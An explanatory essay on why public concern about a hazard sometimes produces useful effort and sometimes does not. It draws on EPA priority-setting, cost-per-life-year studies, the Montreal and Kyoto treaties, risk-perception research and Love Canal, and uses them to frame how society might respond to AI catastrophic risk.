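# Which features of a hazard determine whether public concern produces useful effort

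## What makes a surge of concern useful?

When a hazard becomes prominent, money, research and law often follow, but they do not always reduce the hazard. American pollution policy has an example of each outcome. Sewage and industrial chemicals in rivers were among the obvious problems when the United States founded its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970, and the agency worked on them for years. By 1987 some of the remaining risk looked fairly low. Richard Morgenstern, who then directed the agency's policy analysis, attributed this to the agency's work in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987). Chemical waste topped the public's list of environmental worries by the mid-1980s, and EPA was working hard on it, but its risk seemed low to him even though little had been done earlier to control it. On that reading, the new programmes had little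 national risk to remove.

The question of what makes public concern useful matters now because of AI catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI, through misuse or its own behaviour, causes mass death or permanent loss of human control. People who want something done about this risk often hope that more public concern will lead to action. Past hazards are the main evidence on whether it will.

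### From concern to a smaller hazard

Salience can lead to effort, and effort can reduce the hazard. Salience is how prominent a hazard is in news, public opinion and politics at a given time. A surge is a rapid rise in the money, people, research or rule-making devoted to a hazard after it becomes salient. Effort is useful if it lowers the hazard at a cost comparable with other ways of preventing similar harm, so even a very large surge can contain hardly any useful effort.

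Governments usually respond to public concern. In 1972 Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, realises what solving it would require and gradually loses interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this idea by counting the 2,071 times the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Activity in a policy area peaked either during the period of greatest public concern or in the period just after. It then fell, but across five policy areas it still averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. Environmental policy had no such organisational changes before the 1960s, 11 in that decade and 22 between 1970 and mid-1982. A burst of attention can therefore leave behind institutions that outlast it. These institutions are evidence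 of effort, but counting them doesn't show whether they made anyone safer.

Four things can go wrong along the way:

1. No effort follows. In polls that the EPA Journal (1987) reported, Americans ranked chemical plant accidents third among environmental risks, yet Morgenstern lists accidental toxic releases among the areas where EPA did little. Effort can also drain away while the harm continues. *Comparing priority received by global health issues*, which follows four infectious diseases from 2000 to 2022, finds that diarrhoeal disease lost funding and clinical trials despite its higher burden.
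2. Effort goes to the wrong hazard, or to the wrong part of the right one. Waste sites may be an example of the first. For the second, Terry Davies of the Conservation Foundation complained in the EPA Journal that each pollution programme minded only its own narrow task, so that much "control" simply moved the pollution somewhere else.
3. Effort goes to work that cannot yet succeed. In 1987, by Morgenstern's account, scientists understood the toxicology of only several hundred of the thousands of potentially toxic chemicals on the market, and a rule for any of the others would have been a guess. Research to fill such a gap is a different matter, and Morgenstern expected it to be among the most profitable first steps on a neglected problem. The mistake is to pay for a remedy before anyone has one.
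4. The response costs more than the harm. Here the hazard is real and the measure may even work, but the price is too high, as critics say of the retreat from nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

Poorly targeted effort, as a term, covers both the wrong target and the premature remedy.

### What a year of life costs

Net cost per year of life saved is the most direct test of usefulness. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) used published economic analyses to calculate it for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to asbestos controls. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury reduction (such as car safety and fire prevention), and $2.8 million for toxin control.

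A programme that spent $28 million on medical measures at their median cost per life-year would save about 1,470 life-years, while one that spent the same amount on toxin controls at their median cost would save 10. The second programme would save less than a hundredth as many life-years even if its staff were competent, the toxin were real and exposure fell measurably.

Tammy Tengs and John Graham, who supervised the research at Harvard, then took 185 of the measures and estimated that spending the same money on the cheapest ways of saving lives would save 60,200 more people every year. Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder", and the number was widely cited in Congress as an argument against regulation. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the underlying studies and found that they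 did not support this argument. EPA had put into force only 11 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the original study were toxin controls that no regulator had adopted. No agency had even proposed the most expensive one, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year.

Tengs replied that their work was never an analysis of the regulatory system, and that firms might have carried out some unissued rules voluntarily. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, thought this implausible given how much the rules would have cost, and she seems right. The medians describe available options more than actual spending. Agencies often dropped the unissued rules because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits, which suggests, if anything, that cost restrains regulators even when the public is worried.

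Her other objection concerns what the studies count. In her own summary for the National Center for Policy Analysis, an advocacy think tank, Tengs gives the example of controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. They cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life a decade, which Tengs converts to $5.4 million per life-year. That is $28 million per death averted, so each death counts for only about five life-years. The figure is low partly because cancer mostly kills the old, and partly because Tengs and Graham reduced future benefits by 5 per cent for each year of delay, so that a life-year thirty years off counts for less than a quarter of one today. They also left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems.

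These choices matter, but the second programme in the example still does far worse than the first. If all ten of its life-years lay thirty years ahead, counting them at full value would raise the total to about 43, compared with 1,470 for the first programme. Errors in the underlying estimates can be larger than this fourfold change. Heinzerling points out that two analyses of arsenic control at glass plants came to $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year, a factor of more than twenty. The medians for medicine and toxin control differ by even more, a factor of nearly 150. A table of 50 regulations published in 1992 by OMB, the White House budget office, also shows a wide spread, with the cost of saving one statistical life ranging from several hundred thousand dollars to billions. Cost per life-year is therefore accurate enough to identify very large differences between programmes, but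 it is a poor way to rank programmes whose results are close.

A yardstick that discounts future deaths works worst for catastrophes far in the future. Heinzerling notes that at a 5 per cent discount rate, a billion deaths five centuries from now count for less than one death today. Anyone who applies the yardstick to such a hazard has to choose a discount rate first, and that choice can determine the result.

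### Where experts and the public see the risk

A second measure is how closely effort matches experts' judgments of risk. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 EPA managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems on four scales: cancer, other harm to health, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials. EPA published the results as *Unfinished Business*. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared the rankings with Roper Organization polls from 1984 to 1986, and Morgenstern compared the rankings with the agency's effort.

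| Problem | Task force's view of the risk | Public's ranking, out of 15 | EPA's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | 1st | High |
| Pesticide residues on food | High to medium | 7th | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10th | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | 15th | Low |

EPA's effort matched public concern in polls more closely than it matched experts' assessments of risk. *Reducing Risk* (1990), a review by the agency's Science Advisory Board, reported little correlation between the resources a problem received and the relative risk it posed. The board explained that the public took its concern to Congress, Congress passed a law for each problem, and EPA carried out the laws one by one without comparing them.

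The differences in the table reflect more than public ignorance. Allen says that the public lacked information, but people knew more about waste than the headline ranking suggests. While 76 per cent called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, only 16 per cent thought toxic waste was close enough to home to threaten their own health. The public and the task force were also answering different questions. The task force deliberately ignored whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fairly shared. The public cares about these things, and a government may have good reason to weigh them.

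The expert column also has weaknesses. Data were so scarce that the rankings rest largely on the participants' judgement, and the task force did not consider which risks could be reduced, or at what cost. Spending more on a modest risk with a cheap remedy may do more good than spending it on a large risk with no remedy. Morgenstern still favoured moving resources towards the neglected problems because the first steps in any area are usually the cheapest, but he presented this as a suspicion, without supporting analysis.

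A ranking of present risk also cannot show what past effort achieved. A river that regulators cleaned up and a dump that was never very dangerous can end with similar scores. Telling them apart requires the third yardstick, whether the hazard fell by more than it would have anyway. Agencies do not naturally record this. Morgenstern describes EPA trying to shift its managers from counting permits, inspections and enforcement actions to tracking the health and ecological improvements those were supposed to bring.

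### Six features that might explain the difference

Allen's account of the waste sites contains some likely causes. The risk was intrusive and involuntary, and there was someone to blame, whereas indoor air pollution comes from many familiar sources that people find useful. Six such features recur in the history of hazards.

Dread is how catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary and horrifying a hazard feels to people, as measured in surveys. It may draw attention to the hazard without directing effort to the right place. Visible victims, harmed people whom others can name, picture and link to the hazard, may persuade a legislature to act when statistics have not. Scientific agreement means that the relevant experts broadly agree on whether a hazard is real, what causes it and how large it is. Without it, opponents have a reason to ask for delay. An available fix is a known measure that reduces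 the hazard and whose success people can check. Industry opposition is most likely where action would bring concentrated losses, which fall heavily on a few organised firms, and diffuse gains, which are spread thinly over many people. Organised campaigners can give a hazard a constituency, a group that keeps pressing for action after news coverage fades.

### What past cases can show

Much of the evidence on these features comes from a small number of case histories. Even if each feature were simply present or absent, six features would make 64 combinations, and a dozen well-documented hazards could cover at most 12 of them. The features also tend to occur together. Several helpful ones were present in the case of the 1987 ozone treaty, so nobody can tell from that case alone which of them mattered.

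Well-known hazards are a biased sample. Historians seldom study hazards that never attracted attention, and a hazard that regulators controlled early may look in retrospect as if it had never been serious. Hindsight also biases the description of each case, because a fix looks "available" once it has worked, and whoever judges how far the scientists agreed usually knows the outcome. Statistical studies avoid some of these problems, but they tend to cover only one step in the process, as Peters and Hogwood's study of 2,071 events covers the step from salience to effort. The most informative comparisons are between hazards that were alike in most respects and differed in one, and the evidence that a feature matters is stronger when such a comparison and the statistics agree.

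Even with better cases, whether we call effort useful depends on how large we think the hazard is. For rivers and dumps, experts could at least argue over measured exposures. AI catastrophic risk has no past event to count, and informed people disagree widely about how likely it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 billion programme would halve the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people. If the initial chance is 1 per cent, the programme costs $2,000 for each expected death it averts, which is a bargain by any standard above. If it is one in a million, the programme costs $20 million per expected death averted. Underreaction and overreaction both count as failures, and the probability determines which is the greater worry. Anyone who calls the response to AI too weak or too strong is therefore assuming a probability, whether or not they state it.

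## Why did the ozone layer get an effective treaty when the climate did not?

Ozone depletion and climate change have much in common. In both cases industry releases gases that stay in the atmosphere for decades or longer, much of the harm falls on later generations, and no country can solve the problem alone. Governments responded to each with a treaty. In the two decades after the Montreal Protocol of 1987, global emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals fell by more than 95 per cent. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions only in industrial countries, the United States never ratified it, and global emissions kept rising.

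### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

Early refrigerators used fluids that could burn or poison people, and manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safer alternative. They later put CFCs into air conditioners and, above all, spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone in a catalytic chain, in which each chlorine atom survives the reaction and goes on to destroy more. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, and a 1971 estimate suggested that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

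American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before their government acted, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) by the law professor Cass Sunstein. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, fought back, and one of its executives told a Senate panel that the hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer was "purely speculative". Congress nevertheless authorised the EPA in 1977 to regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. In 1978 the agency banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols, and American production of these aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent at little cost.

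Most Europeans took little interest. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British producer, had influence with the British government, and European countries mostly settled for voluntary codes. American interest faded. After Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 the US government did little for two years, and in 1982 members of the US delegation to the ozone talks said that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing, but the Europeans refused.

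In 1985, a scientific paper reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. By 1987 the "hole" was as large as the United States. In 1986 DuPont began to support an international freeze on CFC emissions as a precaution, though it still maintained that CFCs posed no imminent danger. It later joined other producers in pledging to stop making CFCs.

DuPont's reasons remain unclear, as Sunstein admits. Research on safe substitutes was going well, CFCs were not especially profitable, the company had a reputation to protect, and it expected to beat foreign rivals in the market for replacements. European officials suspected that American firms had already developed substitutes in secret. DuPont could have had all these motives without thinking the hazard was serious, but some of them depended on a treaty that would bind its competitors. The company warned that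 without broad participation, other manufacturers would move production to countries outside the agreement.

In 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze on ozone-depleting chemicals, a cut of at least half and their eventual near-elimination. Inside the administration, OMB resisted the strong controls that EPA wanted. The President's Council of Economic Advisers then calculated that the value of preventing skin-cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, and EPA's side won. The United States entered the negotiations proposing a 95 per cent cut, while the European Community wanted a freeze. In Montreal that September, delegates from more than sixty countries agreed to cut CFCs by 50 per cent by 1998. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years before cutting it, and they received financial help, initially $400 million.

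In London in 1990, the parties went further and agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000. By then ICI also saw a chance to profit from the substitutes. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons, replacements that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), 164 parties have ratified the amendment, and it should avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

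### What scientists knew in September 1987

Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before any official body had named the cause of the ozone hole. They had measurements of the loss over Antarctica and Molina and Rowland's explanation of how CFCs destroy ozone, which much of the research since 1974 had supported. They also had a 1986 assessment by a NASA and WMO group, which concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. In 1988, a NASA panel identified CFCs as the primary cause of the hole. Sunstein counts this panel among the influences on the Montreal negotiations, but it reached its conclusion after the treaty was signed, so it could only have influenced later steps, such as the London phase-out.

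The hole was also a surprise. Molina and Rowland had predicted a gradual loss, but the Antarctic loss is seasonal. A ring of winds traps very cold air over the pole, icy clouds form in it, and reactions on the cloud particles allow chlorine and bromine to destroy ozone quickly.

Delegates coped with the uncertainty by making the treaty easy to change. Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), points to a clause that lets the parties adjust the limits without full consensus. They could start with a 50 percent cut and deepen it as the evidence came in. The United States had already acted on even less evidence. Grundmann stresses in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012) that when Congress passed the 1977 law, nobody had measured a fall in ozone, a rise in ultraviolet radiation or any harm.

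### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The official 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if policies stay as they are, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). WMO also reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole. The executive summary of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2026*, has been published, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

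The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, yet the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds and still expects recovery later this century. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000. His estimate is more useful than the yearly rankings because it separates the effect of lower chemical levels from that of the weather.

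Some emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals are still legal. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, identify industrial emissions as a cause of the delay in recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these leaks and debris from spacecraft could together set recovery back by up to a decade.

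### Sunstein's explanation

Sunstein argues that the United States backed the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol largely because it expected to gain from Montreal and lose from Kyoto. The table gives his figures for the United States in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with all parties | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
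| Montreal's limits, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, with all parties | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's limits, United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures come from the EPA, which projected at the time of the treaty that skin cancer would cause more than five million deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures from *Warming the World* (2000), by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They put the American cost at $325 billion if industrial countries could trade emission permits with one another, $91 billion with worldwide trading, and $852 billion with no effective trading. The benefits were small because China, India and other developing countries had no limits, and because the industrial countries had promised to cut emissions only slightly below 1990 levels. Nordhaus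 and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by 0.03 °C by 2100.

On Sunstein's figures, the United States stood to gain from adopting Montreal's limits even if no other country did, but would have lost from Kyoto's even if every country complied. Neither treaty therefore fits the prisoner's dilemma that economists often use to describe global pollution, in which each country does better by polluting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. The United States still needed other countries for a lasting solution to ozone loss. In the projections that Sunstein cites, the ozone layer would shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, by 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and by 1.2 per cent with the treaty.

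His best evidence may be that Britain resisted ozone controls and championed climate ones, while the United States did the opposite. A general national taste for environmental rules can't explain either country's positions. Costs explain more of the reversal. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs. But by 1997 its greenhouse emissions were already 5 per cent below the 1990 level, and Germany's were 10 per cent below because East German industry had collapsed. Their Kyoto targets therefore required much less than they seemed to, while American emissions were growing.

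The size of EPA's benefit figure depends heavily on its long horizon and low discount rate. A rougher global estimate, which Sunstein builds from a 1997 Canadian study, runs only to 2060 and includes just 333,500 skin-cancer deaths averted by the treaty, about a fifteenth of the deaths EPA projected for Americans alone by 2165. The treaty still looks worthwhile on this smaller figure. It costs $235 billion, and the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials are $459 billion, without counting deaths averted. If preventing deaths were the only benefit, each death averted would cost about $700,000, a fortieth of the cost at the phosphorus plants in Tengs's example.

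### How much of the explanation survives

Magraw, who worked in the US government from 1992 to 2001, says that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in its Kyoto policy. The estimates available then disagreed. An early Clinton administration study put the energy cost for an average family at $70 to $110 a year, whereas an industry-funded study found a cost of $2,700 a year per household. The dates also suggest that the figures in the table did not shape US policy. In 1997, before the Kyoto conference and three years before Nordhaus and Boyer's book was published, the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. Magraw also says that the Senate never voted on the Kyoto Protocol itself, because no president submitted it.

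He offers other causes: Congresses hostile to regulation, bitter partisanship, and a Bush administration that had ties to the oil industry and disliked multilateral agreements. Several of these came too late to explain the 95–0 vote, which happened under Bill Clinton. Hostility to regulation can't be a sufficient explanation, since the Reagan administration generally shared it and still signed the Montreal Protocol.

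Grundmann, who studies science and policy, disputes the other half of the argument, saying that cost-benefit analysis did not drive the American position on ozone and that Sunstein added this explanation afterwards. In his account, a coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials at EPA, NASA and the State Department won despite long resistance from the White House. Chance helped them, because American manufacturers wanted European rivals to face the same rules and German Greens had entered parliament for the first time. Grundmann and Sunstein both rely on *Ozone Diplomacy*, a history by the American diplomat Richard Benedick. Sunstein quotes Benedick calling the Council of Economic Advisers' study a "major break".

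Both can be right. The study appeared in 1987, after the coalition had formed and the Senate had voted. It helped one side win an argument inside the administration, but it did not create the policy. Sunstein himself cites the historian Edward Parson, who gave most of the credit to a group of activist officials who held to an extreme negotiating position.

Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan of the Congressional Budget Office accept, in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), that perceived national costs and benefits matter, but they think Sunstein's damage estimates give too little weight to catastrophe. The estimates draw on Nordhaus and Boyer, who took experts' guesses at the chance of losing a quarter of world income and in effect converted that chance into a smaller but certain loss. Someone buying insurance would pay more than that to avoid the disaster. This is a good reason to think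 that climate action was worth more to Americans than the table suggests, though it doesn't show that senators thought so in 1997. Their objection to Sunstein's proposed remedy is stronger. He would attract China with generous emission permits that it could sell, but much of the money would come from the United States, which would make its own balance of costs and benefits worse.

A weaker version of Sunstein's argument still holds. American politicians believed that the Montreal Protocol was cheap and protected Americans, and that the Kyoto Protocol was expensive and left out China and India. These beliefs limited what any president could get through the Senate. They don't explain how ozone reached the agenda, and the exact figures mattered little outside one dispute in 1987. Montreal was also cheap partly because of earlier concern, since shoppers and the EPA had shrunk the American CFC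 market before the government's economists made their estimates.

### What made CFCs easier to give up

People could do without spray cans, or buy other kinds. Refrigeration and air conditioning needed new chemicals, which were not ready in 1974. Public concern and regulation at home gave American firms a reason to look for them. By 1986 the search was going well enough to change the industry's political position. The eventual cost was below even the $21 billion that EPA had predicted. The surge in public concern helped produce the new chemicals, but it would have achieved much less if they had proved too hard to develop.

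The same few companies that made CFCs were developing the replacements, as Jesse Reynolds, an environmental policy scholar, emphasises in Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times*. These companies sold many other chemicals, so a phase-out threatened one product line but created a market for another. Concentrated interests usually obstruct regulation, but these companies began to favour it once the largest producer could expect to profit from a worldwide ban.

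Under the treaty's trade sanctions, a country that ignored the limits risked losing trade, which Sunstein considers a strong incentive to comply. The sanctions also gave DuPont less reason to fear that cheap CFCs from elsewhere would undercut its substitutes. Rich countries had started phasing out CFCs on their own, and Reynolds thinks the treaty's main purpose was to stop other countries from taking over the business.

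Skin cancer made ozone loss frightening. Reynolds points out that almost everyone in a rich country knows somebody who has died of cancer, and the loss of a "protective shield" is easy to picture. Yet Europeans faced the same cancer risk and for years hardly reacted, so a frightening harm did not guarantee public concern. Ozone loss also had no visible victims, because doctors could not attribute any particular tumour to it. The closest thing to a visible event was the hole over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives.

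### The climate on the same points

In 1997, fossil fuels powered most of the economy, including transport, heating, farming, industry and electricity. No substitute could do all of this at a similar price. Many large companies sold little besides fossil fuels. The industry opposed limits throughout, and companies warned of prohibitive costs. The Kyoto Protocol had no trade sanctions, so a country could ignore its target without much penalty.

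The two problems also differed in whether the countries causing the harm would suffer from it. Industrial countries far from the equator produced most of the CFCs and expected much of the skin cancer. With climate change, the heaviest emitters are often not the most exposed. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5 °C of warming would cost India 4.9 per cent of its national income and Africa 3.9 per cent, but the United States only 0.45 per cent and China 0.22 per cent. None of the six features quite captures this mismatch, and it may matter as much as any of them. It also made the negotiations harder. Developing countries refused binding limits until rich countries had shown that they would cut their own emissions, and the US Senate refused to commit before developing countries did.

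Few Americans pressed their government to act on climate change. In a poll from around 2006, Americans ranked it ninth among environmental problems, well below damage to the ozone layer, which the Montreal Protocol was already repairing.

The cost of solar electricity has fallen by about nine-tenths since 2010, and in most of the world new solar and wind plants now produce power more cheaply than new coal or gas plants. A government can therefore cut emissions from electricity out of self-interest, much as the United States could give up CFC aerosols. Emissions from steel, cement, aviation and farming remain harder to cut, and a grid that relies on sun and wind needs storage or backup. Cheap substitutes also have a different political effect than they did for CFCs. Producers such as DuPont had a reason to support a ban because they could sell the replacements, but most coal companies do not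 make solar panels, so cheap solar power mostly competes with them. Renewable energy does create new firms with an interest in climate policy, which Kyoto's supporters largely lacked in 1997.

### What one pair can show

| Feature | Ozone in 1987 | Climate in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | High in the United States, because of skin cancer | Low among Americans |
| Visible victims | None that anyone could link to ozone loss | Hardly any |
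| Scientific agreement | Broad on the threat from CFCs, incomplete on the hole | Growing on the cause, with wide uncertainty about size and effects |
| Available fix | Close to ready for many uses | None at a similar price |
| Industry opposition | Weakening in the United States, strong in Europe | Strong |
| Organised campaigners | Active, with allies in government | Active, with little public pressure behind them |

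Neither hazard had visible victims, so that feature cannot explain the different outcomes. Governments agreed to the ozone treaty without visible victims or complete scientific agreement. The other four features all favoured a treaty on ozone more than one on climate, at least to some degree.

Comparisons within the ozone case help a little to separate those four. The United States and Europe faced the same hazard with the same science and, at first, the same alternatives to CFC sprays. They differed in public concern and in how much their industries stood to lose, and for a decade only the United States regulated seriously. It is harder to tell why DuPont changed its position, because the discovery of the ozone hole and the progress on substitutes came within about a year of each other. Britain presents the same difficulty, since public opinion turned there at about the time ICI noticed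 the market for replacements. Cheap substitutes probably mattered most, because they lowered the cost for governments and changed what producers wanted. But nobody knows whether DuPont would have supported limits in 1986 if the substitutes had been ready and the public had not been worried about skin cancer.

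## Does dread send effort to the right hazards?

Fear of skin cancer helped push Americans to act early on ozone depletion, and that effort proved useful. Fear of buried chemicals and reactor accidents also produced a great deal of effort, but with more doubtful results. In the 1970s, psychologists began to measure what people react to when they call something risky, which helps in judging whether dread was at fault.

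### How psychologists measure dread

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups of Americans to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. The groups were members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business and service club, and professional risk assessors. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion. According to *Rating the Risks* (1979), the League members and the students ranked nuclear power riskiest, the club members ranked it eighth, and the risk assessors thought it much less risky.

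The experts' ratings followed the estimated number of deaths per year so closely that "risk" apparently meant little else to them. Lay ratings followed deaths only loosely, partly because lay people were thinking about bad years as well as average ones. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and over 25 per cent expected at least 100,000. A safety study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and put the odds against it happening in the coming year at about two million to one. The estimate of 3,300 leaves out deaths from cancers that would appear later, so it may not cover the same deaths as the respondents' estimates.

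Participants also rated each item on nine scales, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. They rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale, but rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, much better. Many of the scales were correlated; for example, participants usually rated the risks they considered voluntary as familiar and controllable too. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying scales behind many correlated ones, reduced the nine to two.

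Slovic (1987) describes two factors in how people perceive hazards, "dread" and "unknown". Dread combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The unknown factor covers harms that are new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood by science. Microwave ovens scored high on the unknown factor but not on dread, while nuclear power scored high on both. Dread better predicted what people wanted from government. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured.

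These are correlations between average answers to questionnaires. Someone who already wanted strict rules for nuclear power may have called it dreadful for that reason. The studies also measure what people want, which is only one influence on what governments do.

### Why strong feelings might misdirect effort

Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that dread can distort priorities by making people concentrate on the outcome and ignore the odds, which they call probability neglect. They cite an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of a $20 penalty or a painful electric shock. As the chance rose from 1 to 99 per cent, the median payment rose from $1 to $18 for the penalty, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

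Zeckhauser and Sunstein then asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Students given a plain description offered a median of $25 to remove a one-in-a-million risk and $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk. Those told that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful offered a median of $200 for the smaller risk and $100 for the larger. The exact figures mean little, because each group had only 13 to 20 students and nobody has a good reason to pay more to remove a smaller risk. In a later class, though, students demanded a median of $50 to accept a shock that day, whether the shock was certain or had a 1 per cent chance of happening.

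Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists one attempt to reproduce part of Rottenstreich and Hsee's work. It failed, with a very small effect in the wrong direction, but it tested attractive prizes, not shocks. The evidence is better for unpleasant outcomes. *Money does not stink* describes an experiment in which people gambled with either real bad smells or the sums of money they would have paid to avoid them. They were less sensitive to probability when the stake was a smell. Probability neglect is therefore probably real for unpleasant outcomes, but how strongly it affects a national budget is unknown.

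Action bias is the tendency to favour precautions that no plausible cost-benefit analysis would justify. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect it to be strongest where officials can claim credit for acting or would be blamed for not acting. Their examples include airport screening and, more speculatively, the Iraq War. They admit that even a measure that hardly reduces a risk may be worthwhile if it calms people, as the sound of mounted police at night does.

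Such examples can overstate the effect of public concern. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission expected the leaked radiation to cause less than one case of cancer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say that the public reaction nevertheless stopped construction of new American reactors for thirty years. The reaction surely contributed, but utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

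### Love Canal and the Superfund law

Kuran and Sunstein (2007), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, first published in 1999, offer a social explanation for why millions of people come to fear the same thing at the same time, which individual psychology doesn't explain. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When some people express alarm in public, others who know little about the hazard treat the alarm as information. People who doubt the danger keep quiet so as not to seem callous. Public discussion becomes more one-sided, examples of danger come to mind more easily, and still more people become alarmed. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Activists can start one deliberately, and sometimes the public benefits because a neglected problem gets attention.

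Their main case is Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. The area became a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses, with a school and a playground on the old canal. In 1976, after several wet years, the canal overflowed, and newspapers reported black sludge and children with burns. Tests found carcinogens in basements, at low levels that the EPA did not consider threatening.

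In 1978 Lois Gibbs, who lived near Love Canal, began going door to door to organise her neighbours. That August the state health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril". The governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families, and President Carter declared an emergency. Within days, scientists were suggesting that officials had overstated the danger, but anyone who said so risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 a leaked study reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, though reviewers later found it badly flawed. In May residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

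By then 80 per cent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on dangerous dumps. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion for five years of clean-ups, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. EPA had been drafting a law before the story broke, but the cascade was crucial to getting the law through Congress.

Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody ever proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone. They cite state follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends, and a 1982 federal finding that the emergency zone was as habitable as comparison areas. James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi reached a similar view of the wider Superfund programme in *How Costly Is "Clean"?* (1999), a study of 150 sites. They estimated that clean-up at most of these sites would prevent less than a tenth of one cancer case and cost more than $100 million per case averted.

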